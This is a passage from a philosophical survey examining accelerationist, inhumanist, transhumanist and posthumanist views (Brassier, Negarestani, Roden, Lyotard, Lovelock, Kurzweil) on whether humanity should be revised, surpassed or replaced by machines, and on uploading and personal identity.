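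The manifesto's goal is "collective self-mastery", which means people ruling themselves by understanding their society and its technology. Williams and Srnicek deny that technology could achieve this without politics. One of their models is Project Cybersyn, Chile's attempt in the early 1970s to manage its economy through a computer network, which they admit was unsuccessful. They define democracy by this goal, not by voting or discussion, and they think secrecy and exclusion have a place in politics. This is a serious weakness, because elections are one way people discover whether those in charge are serving them. A planning office that judged its own success could claim to have achieved collective self-mastery even if most people objected. Williams and Srnicek call for a central authority under collective control but hardly explain how the collective would control it.

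### Can anyone will the end of willing?

Brassier's objection to Land does not come from any reluctance to think about extinction. As Lê (2018), in *The Decline of Politics in the Name of Science?*, explains, Brassier agrees with Land that thinking about a world without us is a good cure for human vanity. In his 2007 book *Nihil Unbound* he finds this cure in cosmology, which tells us that the sun will decay and that all life in the solar system will end. Nobody has to hasten that. Land, by contrast, asked people to speed up a process that would get rid of them, and at Goldsmiths Brassier argued that this request makes no sense. His argument can be set out as follows:

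1. Land holds that material processes produce thought, and that our picture of the world is an illusion they give off.
2. If so, Land cannot claim that his own theory gives a true picture of those processes.
3. He therefore stops asking whether a thought is true, and asks whether it intensifies the process.
4. Pursuing intensification takes an agent, but the process ends by dissolving every agent.
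5. Nobody will then be left for whom the result could be an achievement, so it is unclear what reason anyone has to work for it now.

Brassier put the difficulty as a question, which Xenogothic quotes: "under what conditions could you will the impossibility of willing?"

A person can will her own inability to will, as a patient does when she agrees to an hour of general anaesthetic. The patient expects to wake up, whereas nobody wakes up at the end of Land's process. But people can also care about what happens after they are gone for good. Someone might sincerely prefer a planet of forests with no people on it, and could work toward it without contradiction. She would need a value that she can hold now and that does not depend on her being there, such as the beauty or richness of the forests. Brassier's argument therefore shows that Land needs a value of this kind, not that nobody can welcome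 the end of humanity. Land, however, has said that criteria from outside the process do not apply to it.

Land could reply that he recommends nothing and only describes what is happening. His 2017 introduction suggests this reply. He thinks people are in no position to criticise the process because "The process is the critique". If he does reply this way, he doesn't need to give reasons for action, since he can describe the process without wanting it to happen.

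This reply requires Land to withdraw his calls for more marketisation, and it leaves the first half of Brassier's argument unanswered. Readers need some way to check whether a description is true, and Land's account of thought removes it. Williams says that for Land even theory becomes a mere stimulant, so Land can no longer justify it.

Brassier also argues, on political grounds, that global capitalism looks impersonal but runs on the ordinary psychology of traders, managers, workers and shoppers. He concludes that a philosopher who helps to speed it up in the name of something inhuman is helping some people get rich. Lê accepts that capitalism may be thoroughly human but thinks Brassier is wrong to turn from politics to science in response, since scientists who don't challenge capitalism will go on working for it.

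### Prometheanism and the jailbreak

Brassier holds that we have no reason to assume a fixed limit to how far people can change themselves and their world. He named this view after Prometheus, who in Greek myth stole fire from the gods and gave it to mortals. He defended it in an essay for the 2014 accelerationist anthology, chiefly against the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy. Dupuy fears that people who engineer life will upset the balance between what human beings are given and what they make. For Dupuy, a life gets its meaning partly from coming to terms with things we did not choose, such as birth, suffering and death. Brassier answers that people can find meaning in suffering, but that this doesn't make it good that they suffer.

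He is right about that, but his conclusion is narrower than it may sound. The fact that no human limit is sacred doesn't mean people should remove any particular one. Someone who sees nothing holy in the present human lifespan could still oppose a drug that doubled it, because dictators would live longer too. Prometheanism rules out only the objection that a limit is sacred, and other objections still have to be argued case by case.

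Brassier's idea of freedom also separates him from Land. As Williams explains it in e-flux, people are free when they follow rules they can justify to themselves, not when they follow their impulses. On this view, a smoker who quits because she promised her daughter is freer than when she smoked on impulse. Land described human beings as vessels for drives and seemed to enjoy the idea. Brassier thinks people ordinarily give in to their drives but can escape this condition through reason.

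Nikolai Fedorov, a philosopher and librarian in nineteenth-century Moscow, was a much earlier Promethean. He thought that science should abolish death, bring back everyone who had ever lived and settle them among the stars. Mackay and Avanessian contrast him with Butler, who wondered whether humans existed only to help machines reproduce. Fedorov gave humans the central role because he thought they could introduce purpose into an indifferent nature, and he called this work the "common task".

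In his 2013 essay "Maximum Jailbreak", the design theorist Benedict Singleton admires Fedorov for treating gravity and death as a prison that people could plan to break out of, but criticises him for keeping Man sacred. In Fedorov's plan, everything in the universe may change except Man, for whose sake it all happens. Singleton thinks escaping changes the one who escapes, and that whoever finally gets free of earthly limits will not be us.

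The criticism is fair, but it creates a problem for Singleton's metaphor. Prisoners dig tunnels because they expect to escape through them. If somebody else will come out instead, the prisoners need a different motive. Fedorov at least was clear that the dead would benefit. Singleton could say that emigrants often leave for the sake of grandchildren who will speak another language and find them old-fashioned. That is a real motive, but it depends on the emigrants caring about those grandchildren and seeing something of themselves in them. So it matters a great deal which changes would mean that the escapees were no longer us.

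### To be human is to answer to reasons

Negarestani argues that changes to the body would not revise the human. *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I* (Negarestani, 2014) distinguishes sentience, the ability to feel and respond, from sapience, the ability to acknowledge a rule as well as conform to one. A falling stone conforms to the law of gravity, and a dog can learn to stop at the kerb, but only someone who can ask whether she *ought* to have stopped is acknowledging a rule. She can also decide that the rule is bad and propose a better one.

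He takes his account of reasons from the American philosopher Robert Brandom. When people make a claim, they commit themselves to whatever follows from it. A waiter who says the soup has no meat in it is also committed to saying it has no chicken in it, whether or not he has thought of that. If a customer finds chicken in the soup, the waiter must take back what he said or explain himself. Brandom compares conversation to keeping score, with each speaker tracking what the others have committed themselves to and what they are entitled to say.

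Negarestani applies this to the word "human". If the human beings that matter are those who can give and ask for reasons, then anyone who calls herself human has made a commitment and must work out what it involves. Since people can correct their reasoning only by more reasoning, she cannot exempt any belief about human nature from revision just because it is old or comfortable. Even the belief that humans need their present bodies is open to revision. He calls this position inhumanism and presents it as humanism carried through to its consequences. On his account, humanity is a commitment that people undertake together, and species membership is irrelevant to it.

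Negarestani also thinks nobody can foresee where the revisions will lead, because reasoning about humanity is non-monotonic. This means that a new premise can cancel an earlier conclusion, which never happens in deductive logic. Everyday reasoning works this way too. Someone who hears that Pip is a bird will conclude that Pip can fly, but will withdraw this on learning that Pip is a penguin. If reasoning about humanity works the same way, its results may be unrecognisable to the people who started it.

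In *The Inhuman*, a short summary, Negarestani (2022) places his view between essentialist humanism and antihumanism. Essentialist humanists believe that humans have a fixed essence, such as a biological structure or a gift from God. Antihumanists deny this and conclude that humans are one kind of object among many. He thinks both views make human importance depend on having an essence. He says he now has some objections to his original essay but does not discuss them there.

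### How a revision might go

The history of deaf education illustrates what he means. Many educated Europeans once regarded speech as the mark of a rational being, and in 1880 an international congress of teachers in Milan voted to prefer speech to signing in schools for the deaf. A teacher from this tradition might have believed that human beings are rational, that rational beings use language, and that language is speech. In 1960 the linguist William Stokoe showed that American Sign Language has a structure of its own, and later research found that signers can state, question and prove whatever speakers can.

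The teacher can hardly deny that his pupils are rational, since they argue with him, so he has to give up the belief that language is speech. He no longer thinks that being human requires the ability to speak. As a result, he has obligations he did not expect when he first called humans rational, such as teaching in sign and supporting interpreters in the courts. He is still a humanist, and probably a better one.

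This example is easy because nobody's body changed and all the pupils were already members of our species. This revision removed "speaking" from the idea of a human being, and a further one could remove "living". Glass Bead warns that the knowledge human reason seeks may displace the human itself, and gives as its example the discovery that the planets do not circle the Earth. Negarestani (2014) accepts this in *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II*. He writes that rational agency is "not personal, individual, or necessarily biological", and after enough revisions it may no longer be useful to call what remains human.

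### Why a market is not a mind

Lê's *Spirit in the Crypt* (2019) says that Negarestani wrote his first book, *Cyclonopedia* (2008), under Land's influence. In *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), Negarestani drew instead on Brandom, the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars and G. W. F. Hegel, whose account of mind developing through history has its own difficulties. The later book treats intelligence as existing only among beings who hold one another accountable to reasons.

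The argument for this goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein. If a person needed a second rule to tell her how to apply the first, she would need a third to apply the second, and she would never begin. So following a rule must rest on something other than more rules, and Wittgenstein held that it rests on a shared practice in which people correct one another. Someone who had only her own impressions to go on could not tell the difference between following a rule and merely thinking she was. No one has the final say in this practice, and the whole group can be wrong, but its members can discover that through the same process of correction.

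This gives Negarestani a reply to Land that doesn't depend on how fast capitalism moves. Markets select some products and eliminate others, but they can't give reasons or be held to earlier claims. By Negarestani's standard, then, a market is not an intelligence. Neither is a machine that could achieve any goal it was given but could not judge whether the goal was worth achieving. This conclusion depends partly on how he defines intelligence, and a machine that didn't meet his definition might still kill everyone.

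Negarestani does not count animals as sapient either. When a vervet monkey gives its leopard call, the others run up into the trees. The call is useful and usually accurate, but another monkey cannot ask the caller how it knows, and the caller cannot take the call back. Negarestani regards such calls as responses to stimuli, not claims. He allows that sentience and sapience lie on a continuum and that the difference depends on what a creature can do, not what it is made of, so no species is permanently excluded.

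He is more optimistic about machines. He thinks people could break the practice of reasoning down into simpler abilities that are not themselves reasoning. If so, engineers could build a machine that had all of them, and it would be one of us in the sense he cares about. Triple Ampersand's *Skeletal Frameworks Against Abject Rot* (2020) goes further and expresses the hope that his programme could in time allow inorganic forms of life.

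A machine would need more than fluent talk to take part in the practice. Chatbots can already produce a reason for almost anything, but a chatbot that gives one user good reasons for a claim and the next user good reasons against it has not committed itself to either. The machine would have to stand by what it said, notice when two of its commitments conflicted, and give one up. It is not obvious how to tell a machine that did this from one that imitated it well. Since Negarestani defines reasoning by what a reasoner does, he may have to accept that a perfect imitation would be reasoning.

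The British philosopher Peter Wolfendale defends a view close to Negarestani's, which Wolfendale calls rationalist inhumanism. He keeps the humanist's respect for beings who govern themselves by reason, but separates it from the biology and psychology of *Homo sapiens*. He, too, holds that a person made of silicon would be owed what any person is owed.

### When revision becomes replacement

Two hypothetical worlds in the year 2400 are inhabited only by machines that reason well. In the first, people changed themselves over many generations, arguing about each change, and those who disliked a change could refuse it. In the second, a company built reasoning machines that drove people off the land and then established an excellent civilisation of their own. Most of us would say that people in the first world revised humanity, while the machines in the second replaced it.

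Negarestani's definition of the human fits both worlds, since the inhabitants of each give and ask for reasons. The worlds differ in how they came about, which matters to Negarestani because he holds that revising the human requires "communal assessment". The company in the second world made no such assessment with the people it evicted, and so failed to treat them as beings who are owed reasons. This is a good reason to call the second world a crime, and neither Land nor Verdon could give it.

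But Negarestani does not always write as if everyone were owed a hearing. He describes the revisions as a programme "over which human has no hold", and says that refusing to adapt to the growth of reason ends in cataclysm. If reason has its own course, which people must follow or perish, then anyone who objects to a change is only an obstacle, as objectors were for Land. Negarestani can avoid this conclusion if he means that no one can decide in advance what the best argument will be, but not if he means that reason will follow its course whether or not anyone is persuaded.

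In *Accelerationism, Prometheanism and Mythotechnesis*, O'Sullivan admires Negarestani's project but objects that it leaves out feeling and art. He says that reason may exceed the human body, but that there is also more to a human being than reason. Even the first world may therefore have lost something, since its machines of 2400 might be perfectly rational without ever having laughed at a funeral or sung a child to sleep. Negarestani could reply that people who value these things are free to say so, and that their attachment counts as a reason like any other. If so, it may be a good enough reason to stop revising the human. People can be obliged to justify their human attachments without being obliged to give them up, and Negarestani offers no argument that a community of reasoners who decided to keep their bodies would be making a mistake.

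### Does reason restore the old ladder?

For much of Western history, philosophers ranked animals above plants, and humans above both because humans could reason. Critical posthumanists reject that ranking, but Negarestani seems to bring it back when he accuses his opponents of sliding from sapience down to sentience and jokes about an ethics that would have us be good to vegetables.

Ranking beings by their capacity for reason has also been used against people. Slaveholders claimed that the people they enslaved lacked full reason. *Notes on Blacceleration* (Dean, 2017) quotes the critic Kodwo Eshun's remark that most African-Americans "owe nothing to the status of the human". A standard that once excluded enslaved people might well exclude others.

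Negarestani's best defence is that reasoning helped to expose the lie. In 1852 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, pointed out that Virginia punished enslaved people for dozens of crimes. By holding them responsible, he argued, the state had already admitted that they were moral and intelligent beings. Negarestani admires this kind of argument, which shows people what their own practices commit them to. But the argument did not free anyone in Virginia. People who control the standard can ignore a good argument for a long time, so it matters who applies the standard as well as what the standard is.

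The defence also doesn't help animals, or people who will never be able to argue. A newborn baby cannot give reasons, and nobody thinks this makes it all right to hurt one. The ability to give reasons determines who can be held responsible for their actions, but the ability to suffer is a much better guide to who can be harmed. If Negarestani's distinction is only about responsibility, it is sound but implies nothing about whose pain matters. He would need a further argument to show that sapient beings matter more in every way.

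A similar choice arises about machines that reason better than we do. They have the same standing as humans if sapience is a threshold that both have passed, but they rank above us, as we rank above monkeys, if it is a scale. Negarestani mostly describes a threshold, but he also says that intelligence ought to keep enhancing itself, which suggests a scale.

### What they say about humanity's future

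Williams and Srnicek do not predict that anything will replace humanity. They fear ecological collapse and hope that people will eventually expand beyond the Earth and "our immediate bodily forms". Brassier expects extinction in the very long run, with no successor. Singleton thinks those who escape earthly limits will be different beings. Negarestani makes no forecast, but his principles do not guarantee that biological humanity will continue.

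Left and rationalist accelerationists rank futures by how far those who live in them can govern themselves. For the manifesto, this means a society in control of its economy. For Negarestani and Wolfendale, it means beings who can revise their lives for good reasons. A machine that was merely faster or more powerful would not be superior by this measure.

Left and rationalist accelerationists all want to hasten change, but only if it is directed. Williams and Srnicek want an organised public to direct it, while the rationalists want it guided by reason, which leaves open what should happen when most people are not convinced.

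Human beings continue to exist in the manifesto's future. In Negarestani's, the practice of giving and asking for reasons continues, and successive beings could carry it on forever after the last human body is gone. That may be enough for someone who values argument itself, but anyone who loves particular people will want to know whether those people were consulted.

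## Transhumanist and posthumanist philosophers on humans, animals and machines

Negarestani thinks people should revise what "human" means wherever the reasons lead. Many writers call the result "posthuman", but they use the word for very different things. Transhumanists use it for a person whom technology has made much healthier or cleverer than anyone alive today. Critical posthumanists want people to stop ranking humans above animals and machines, which requires no change to the body. The British philosopher David Roden uses the word for descendants of humans that have broken away from human society. The French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard moved furthest from a human-centred view, with a story about the end of the Earth in which people are a temporary form of energy.

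### Transhumanism and the unfinished human

Transhumanists want people to exceed their biological limits, but expect some continuity between humans and what they become. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the name in his 1957 essay *Transhumanism*. He compares humanity to a man appointed managing director of evolution without being asked and without being able to refuse. The job is to realise human potential as fully as possible. Huxley doesn't mention thinking machines in the essay, and instead wants better education, beautiful towns and training in spiritual experience, so that ordinary people can develop abilities they now waste.

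Huxley defines transhumanism as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". He then predicts an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man, whom biologists now place in another species, *Homo erectus*. He may have meant only that our way of life would change that much. If he meant that our nature would, the prediction is hard to reconcile with his definition.

Huxley also calls the well-developed personality "the highest product of evolution", which puts people above every other animal. He was a committed eugenicist from his student days, so his demand for "quality of people, not mere quantity" suggests that he ranked people as well as species.

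Nick Bostrom defines a posthuman more exactly, in a passage quoted in Roden's *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013), as a being with at least one "posthuman capacity", such as the ability to stay healthy or think far better than any present human could without new technology. A woman who was still in good health at 300 would qualify, even if she was ordinary in every other way. On Bostrom's definition, then, people can become posthuman without being replaced.

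Transhumanists often present such changes as a continuation of what humans have always done. According to a review of Adam Kirsch's book *The Revolt Against Humanity* in The New York Review of Books, Max More, a founder of the movement, claims the Renaissance writer Pico della Mirandola as a forerunner. Pico imagined God telling man that he alone could choose his own shape. The reviewer adds that someone with spectacles or a pacemaker is arguably posthuman already. But a series of small, ordinary changes can still produce beings very different from today's humans.

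### Kurzweil's six epochs

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gives transhumanism a history of the universe. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he divides it into six epochs, according to where information is stored:

1. Physics and chemistry: in the structure of atoms and molecules.
2. Biology: in DNA.
3. Brains: in patterns of nerve cells.
4. Technology: in the designs of hardware and software.
5. Merger: human intelligence combines with the technology it has made.
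6. The universe wakes up: intelligence spreads from the Earth and saturates matter and energy everywhere.

In Kurzweil's account, humans build the technology of the fourth epoch and merge with it in the fifth, so machines do not push them aside. Yet in a passage that The New York Review of Books quotes, he predicts that by 2100 the machine part of our intelligence will be "trillions of trillions of times more powerful" than an unaided human mind. The biological part would then be a tiny fraction of the whole. Kurzweil still calls the whole human, because he thinks seeking to go beyond its limits is what defines our species. By this definition, almost anything we became would count as human, so the promise that humanity will continue doesn't guarantee much.

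Some people want to merge with machines because they are afraid of them. Elon Musk founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016, hoping that "symbiosis" with AI would keep people from becoming obsolete. A person who merges for this reason may think the result is better than becoming obsolete, but not better than a human life.

Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, questions whether these future beings would keep human motives. He points out that transhumanists explain human ambition by natural selection, but expect minds without genes or families to go on colonising the galaxy, as if technology only supplied "new means toward old ends". He thinks an advanced civilisation would more probably stay near home and use its resources efficiently. If he is right, even successors who remembered being us might share very few of our goals.

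Ćirković may be too quick to dismiss selection, though. If some digital minds enjoy copying themselves and others don't, the copiers will soon outnumber the rest, even without genes. Selection would then preserve the urge to expand, but not necessarily anything we value.

Transhumanism can also leave room for those who do not change. Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, describe humanity as passing from a biological to a postbiological stage, but they say biological structures need not disappear. They imagine a society of people, machines, cyborgs and perhaps augmented apes and dolphins, living by different values and cooperating when they wish. This depends on resources being so abundant that nobody has to compete for them, and Ćirković's copiers could use up any abundance.

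### When the original survives the copying

Uploading means scanning a brain in enough detail to run the mind on a computer. It requires substrate independence, the thesis that minds can run on materials other than living tissue. Suppose that thesis is true, and that Teresa, who has an incurable cancer, pays a clinic for a harmless brain scan. A computer in the next room starts to run the upload, who remembers growing up and lying down in the scanner, and is delighted that the procedure has worked. Teresa sits up still ill, not realizing that the scan is over, and dies a month later.

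The upload and the woman on the bed are different people. Only one of them has cancer, and within an hour they have different memories. If both were the woman who arrived that morning, they would be the same person as each other. So at most one of them can be her, and the woman on the bed has a much stronger claim because she has only been scanned. The upload is a new person with Teresa's memories.

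Now suppose the clinic uses a scanner that destroys the brain as it reads it. The upload is the same as before, but nobody sits up on the bed. It would be strange if a death in one room could make the upload in another room Teresa, so destructive uploading probably replaces people too. It looks more like survival only because no living original remains to compare with the upload.

The philosopher Derek Parfit, who described a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), agreed that the copy is a different person but thought this hardly matters. In his view, people have reason to want survival only so that someone carries on their memories, intentions and character. That might console Teresa if she wants somebody to finish her memoirs, but it will not if she wants to see the spring. Parfit has to persuade her that the second wish rests on a mistake about what a person is.

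Kurzweil also discusses the case in which the original survives, and admits that he would not regard a copy as himself while he was still there. He finds gradual replacement more promising. In this procedure, surgeons exchange a few brain cells at a time for artificial ones while the patient stays awake, so there is only one person throughout. But if the surgeons kept the old cells and put them back together, there would be two people, and the one with the old cells would have a strong claim to be the original patient.

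Moravec's picture of former humans among the stars depends on whether people survive uploading. If uploading replaces them, none of his Exes was ever human, although some would remember being human. Human memories and knowledge would continue, but the people who had hoped to live for ever would be dead.

### Critical posthumanism and the end of the ranking

Critical posthumanists also think that humans are continuous with animals and machines, but they draw a different conclusion. In "A Manifesto for Cyborgs" (1985), the American theorist Donna Haraway argued that science had broken down the boundary between humans and animals, and that machines had blurred the one between organisms and artefacts. Apes use tools and live in complex societies, while people rely on machines to see, remember and stay alive. Haraway welcomed this confusion because people had often appealed to what was "natural"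 to justify keeping women subordinate, and a cyborg, being part organism and part machine, has no natural state to return to.

Haraway's later work is more about dogs than cyborgs. In *When Species Meet* (2008), she describes training with her dog for obstacle competitions, where each has to learn to read the other. She also liked the idea that only a tenth of the cells in her body contained a human genome. Later estimates put the proportion nearer to half, but that still leaves a great many bacteria, which she depended on to digest food. She came to dislike the word "posthumanist" and called herself a "compostist" instead.

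Rosi Braidotti, an Italian-Australian philosopher, objects in *The Posthuman* (2013) that the "Man" traditionally ranked above other beings never included everybody. He was usually European, male and able-bodied, and people who did not resemble him ranked lower. She proposes valuing the life that all species share. But she also notes that the biotechnology industry already disregards the boundaries between species, since it treats seeds, mice and human cells alike as things to sell. Ending the ranking does not by itself protect anyone, because humans and animals can also be made equal by denying importance to both, as Land did.

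Cary Wolfe, in *What Is Posthumanism?* (2010), calls transhumanism an intensification of humanism. Humanists pictured a rational mind that masters its animal body, and transhumanists hope to complete that mastery by leaving the body behind. Wolfe discusses Temple Grandin, an autistic animal scientist who says she thinks in pictures and who designed cattle yards by noticing what frightened the cattle. Her case suggests that language is not the only medium for intelligent thought. Negarestani could reply that Grandin also explains her designs in words, which is how other people can check them.

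None of these writers wants humanity to disappear. *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism* (2026) describes critical posthumanism as moving humans out of the centre without being against them, and gives humans a special responsibility not to "argue themselves out of the picture". That responsibility is hard to reconcile with the rejection of all ranking, unless it means only that humans have powers that other animals lack. In practice, nobody can avoid ranking altogether. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic to a child puts the child's life above the lives of billions of bacteria, and critical posthumanists presumably want her to. They have a much stronger case against a single hierarchy in which those who reason best may use everyone below them.

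### Hayles on minds without bodies

N. Katherine Hayles, a literary critic who trained as a chemist, begins *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) with a scene from Moravec's *Mind Children*. A robot surgeon reads and destroys a patient's brain layer by layer, and the patient wakes up inside a computer. Hayles wanted to know how someone as intelligent as Moravec had come to find this plausible.

Hayles traces this idea to the 1940s, when the engineer Claude Shannon defined the information in a message by how improbable that message was among all those the sender could have chosen. His definition does not depend on what the message means or what carries it. This suited telephone engineers, who had to send every kind of message over the same wires. The physicist Donald MacKay proposed a definition that included the message's effect on the listener, but this was much harder to measure, and Shannon's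 prevailed. Hayles argues that people then began to treat the pattern as essential and the material carrying it as incidental, first with messages and later with minds.

Hayles objects that information always exists in some material, and that the human body shapes human thought. A transhumanist can accept the first point, since an uploaded mind would run on a computer, and a mind that needs a body may not need its original one. Her point about the body is the stronger objection. An upload that never felt tired, hungry or short of breath might soon stop resembling the person it was copied from. Engineers could also simulate the person's lungs, stomach and hormones, but they would then be conceding that the mind was not just in the brain.

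### The disconnection thesis

Roden's speculative posthumanism claims only that technology could produce descendants of humans that are no longer human, and does not recommend this. In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) calls it an "egregious mistake" to confuse this claim with transhumanism, which is a view about what would be good. A summary of his book from IEET, an institute that studies emerging technologies, says he shares the transhumanists' fascination with technology and the critical posthumanists' suspicion that the unified, rational human subject may not last.

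For Roden, a descendant stops being human when it leaves the network he calls the Wide Human, which consists of people and the languages, tools, laws and cities that they depend on and that depend on them. Something belongs to the Wide Human as long as it needs the network in order to keep functioning and contributes to it in some way, so a toothbrush and a pet pig both count as wide humans.

A "wide descendant" is anything produced by a technical process that some part of the network, or an earlier wide descendant, has caused. It could be a genetically altered child, an upload, or a robot that other robots designed. The disconnection thesis states that a wide descendant is posthuman if and only if

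1. it has ceased to belong to the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration, or
2. it is a wide descendant of such a being.

In *Posthuman Life* (2014), Roden added that posthumans must be agents, because otherwise every discarded phone would count as posthuman. He calls posthumans "feral technological entities".

Intelligence is not part of Roden's definition of the posthuman. A machine that was better at physics than any physicist, but did research for people in return for their running its power station, would not be posthuman, although it would be under Bostrom's definition. A colony of rather stupid robots that lived on the sea bed, repaired and copied themselves, and pursued their own ends would be posthuman. A pig that escaped into the woods would not, because its ability to live there did not come from technical alteration. Roden wrote in 2013 that AI did not qualify because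 people had to build, maintain and power it, and they still do.

This approach also lets Roden avoid saying what is essential to being human. If there were a human essence, such as moral reasoning, we could identify each way of becoming posthuman by the essential trait it removed, and judge the loss in advance. He doubts that such essences exist, because biologists explain how new species arise by the separation of populations, without appealing to a form that every member shares. However, his thesis does not describe what posthumans would be like. They might think together without sentences, and so have no beliefs of the kind we can state.

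### Can anyone judge posthumans in advance?

Roden thinks people have a duty to consider what their technology may lead to, but that nobody can judge posthumans before they exist. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. The thesis leaves open what posthumans would be like, so their nature has to be learned from evidence.
2. Nobody can know that a technology could produce them until it exists in working form.
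3. Disconnection would be a new kind of event, whose important features become known only by letting the process run.
4. We have an interest in judging posthumans, so we have an interest in making them or becoming them.

He considers the objection that people should not risk a catastrophe until someone shows that it won't happen. He answers that a rule against every uncertain technology would forbid almost any decision, including the decision to give up a technology. A more reasonable rule requires some evidence of danger before banning a technology, and he thinks that evidence will appear only when disconnection is close. He compares us to the nineteenth-century logicians who unknowingly laid the groundwork for computer programming.

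If nobody can judge posthumans in advance, nobody seems to have a reason either to make them or to prevent them. Roden's appeal to our interest in judging them does not solve this problem. A cook who wants to know whether a mushroom is poisonous has no interest in finding out by eating it. His comparison with the logicians shows that people can't foresee the effects of an idea a century ahead, but that is a poor reason to hurry toward the point where the effects become visible and may be hard to stop.

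Roden sounded less confident in 2018. He still held that people can evaluate posthumans only by bringing them about, but he now called this an impasse. Becoming posthuman would change who was making the decision, so nobody could deliberate about it fairly beforehand.

People know at least that posthumans, by definition, would not depend on human society. Butler expected machines to treat people well partly because they would need people to feed and repair them, and a disconnected machine would have no such need. It might be kind for other reasons, but it could also compete with people for land and energy. This gives people a reason for caution, even if they can't tell whether a posthuman's life would be better than their own.

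### Lyotard and the death of the sun

In 1974 Lyotard published *Libidinal Economy*, which accelerationists still quote for its claim that workers took pleasure in what industry did to them. By the 1980s he thought he had made a mistake. In *The Inhuman* (Lyotard, 1991), he distinguishes the inhumanity of a social and technical system that keeps growing from something inhuman inside each person, the speechless helplessness of early childhood, which education never quite removes. He says he was wrong to believe that the growing system could express what is hidden in the soul.

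The book includes "Can Thought Go On without a Body?", a dialogue between two speakers called He and She. He says the only serious question facing humanity is the explosion of the sun in 4.5 billion years. When people die, others survive to think about their deaths, but nobody will be left to know that the sun has exploded. He concludes that the one real task of all research, from dietetics to nuclear physics, is to build hardware that can keep thought running without the Earth. He sees this as continuous with nature. Even a microscopic alga filters information to survive, so in his view "technology wasn't invented by us humans. Rather the other way around".

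She replies that thinking requires more than processing data. When people look at a cup, they are aware that it has a far side, and when they think, they have the same sense of something they have not yet reached. The discomfort of this lack makes them think. She also connects the lack with sexual difference, which she believes makes each of us feel incomplete. She concludes that "We need machines that suffer from the burden of their memory", because otherwise they would have no reason to start thinking.

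Part of this argument is out of date. He cites the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's objection that computers follow rules and can't use vague resemblances as people do, but neural networks now recognise resemblances that no programmer wrote down. Her point about suffering is harder to settle. A machine could start thinking because someone switched it on, but she would answer that it was only calculating, because it felt no lack.

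She grants that humans are only "an effect and carrier" of growing complexity, not its cause. Lyotard does not endorse the theory. In his introduction he calls "development" the ideology of the present time and says that it "needs no finality", speeds up through its own workings, and promises neither freedom nor justice. He wants writers, artists and thinkers to resist it by remembering the helpless child that everyone once was. Land also saw humans as carriers of a larger process, but he supported that process.

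Lyotard wrote about the sun again in the 1990s, in "A Postmodern Fable". *Lyotard’s Brain and/or the Mathematical Universe* explains that the tale contrasts a necessary slide into disorder with a chance movement toward more complex systems, from living cells to language and science. The hero is energy, which takes increasingly complex forms. Humanity is one of these forms, probably a temporary one, and the fable doesn't say what will finally leave the Earth. Because complexity arose by chance, the escape is not guaranteed and would not fulfil a purpose. Lyotard ends by saying that the fable "asks not that it be believed, only that we reflect on it".

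Energy is an odd hero for Lyotard's story because nothing can harm it. Its total amount stays the same even if the sun engulfs the Earth. A reader who hopes that something will escape in time is hoping for thought to survive, which is a human hope. Verdon turned a similar story into advice by attributing a will to the universe, which Lyotard carefully avoids.

### Lovelock's electronic life

Lyotard was wrong that the sun will explode. It is too small, and will instead swell into a red giant in about five billion years. But perhaps within a billion years, it will be bright enough to make the Earth too hot for oceans. James Lovelock, the British scientist who argued that living things help to keep the planet habitable, built his last book around this problem.

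In *Novacene* (2019), Lovelock predicts that electronic beings will soon design and build themselves. He calls them cyborgs, though they contain no flesh, and expects them to think about ten thousand times faster than we do, so watching people would be like watching a garden grow for them. Humans would no longer be the cleverest beings on Earth, but Lovelock does not regret this. He thinks the universe has begun to understand itself through us, and that the cyborgs will continue the work.

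Lovelock also argues that the cyborgs would have a selfish reason to protect plants and other organisms, which help to cool the Earth. He estimates that life on a planet with oceans cannot survive above about 50 °C, and argues that electronic life would also be in danger above that temperature. He expects the cyborgs to protect people too, at least at first.

On this argument, cyborgs would have more reason to preserve plankton than to preserve people. Forests and algae do most of the cooling that living things provide, while humans have recently been warming the planet. Cyborgs could keep the forests and remove humans, put mirrors in space and keep neither, or move somewhere colder. A shared interest in the climate is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't mean cyborgs would need humans.

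### Four positions, with Lovelock beside Lyotard

| | Animals, humans and machines | Will something surpass or replace us? | Does it rank higher? | Should people welcome or hasten it? | Does anything human continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanists | Humans above animals, enhanced or merged humans above both | Yes, preferably our enhanced selves | Yes, by health, intelligence and other capacities | Yes | Yes, but uploading may preserve memories and lose the person |
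| Critical posthumanists | No single ladder, since each depends on the others | They make no forecast | They reject the ranking | They want a new view of humans, not a successor | Yes, embodied humans among other species |
| Roden | People, pets and phones all belong to the Wide Human | Possibly | Nobody can say in advance | He sees an interest in finding out | Descent, and perhaps nothing else |
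| Lyotard | All are ways of organising energy | In the fable, probably | More complex, which he does not call better | No, he calls for resistance | The fable leaves it open |
| Lovelock | Cyborgs are to humans roughly as humans are to plants | Yes, soon | Yes, by speed of thought and understanding | Welcome it | Our effort to understand the universe, and people for a while |

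## Whether biological evolution tends toward intelligence

Moravec, Kurzweil and Sutton all describe the past as a progression toward intelligent machines. If evolution tends toward intelligence, such machines look like the expected next step. If intelligence is a rare accident, the progression from microbes to animals to humans to machines is only a path picked out in hindsight. Similarly, anyone can trace a line of ancestors whose marriages all led to her own birth, even though none of the couples intended that result.

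Astronomers also ask whether evolution tends toward intelligence, because the answer affects how likely it is that other beings able to send signals exist. *Life In The Universe*, a NASA conference volume, explains that such beings probably exist if humans came from a process that recurs. If humans came from a chain of particular events, the odds depend on how likely a similar chain is elsewhere. The thermodynamic argument for effective accelerationism does not settle which account is right, so the evidence has to come from fossils and living things.

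### A rising maximum without an upward drive

The cleverest animals alive today are surely cleverer than anything that lived a billion years ago. The American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that a rise of this kind needs no upward push. In *The Evolution of Life on the Earth* (1994), he starts from the fact that the first living things were about as simple as life can be, a lower limit he calls the "left wall" of complexity. A lineage at the wall can stay there or become more complex, but it cannot become simpler.

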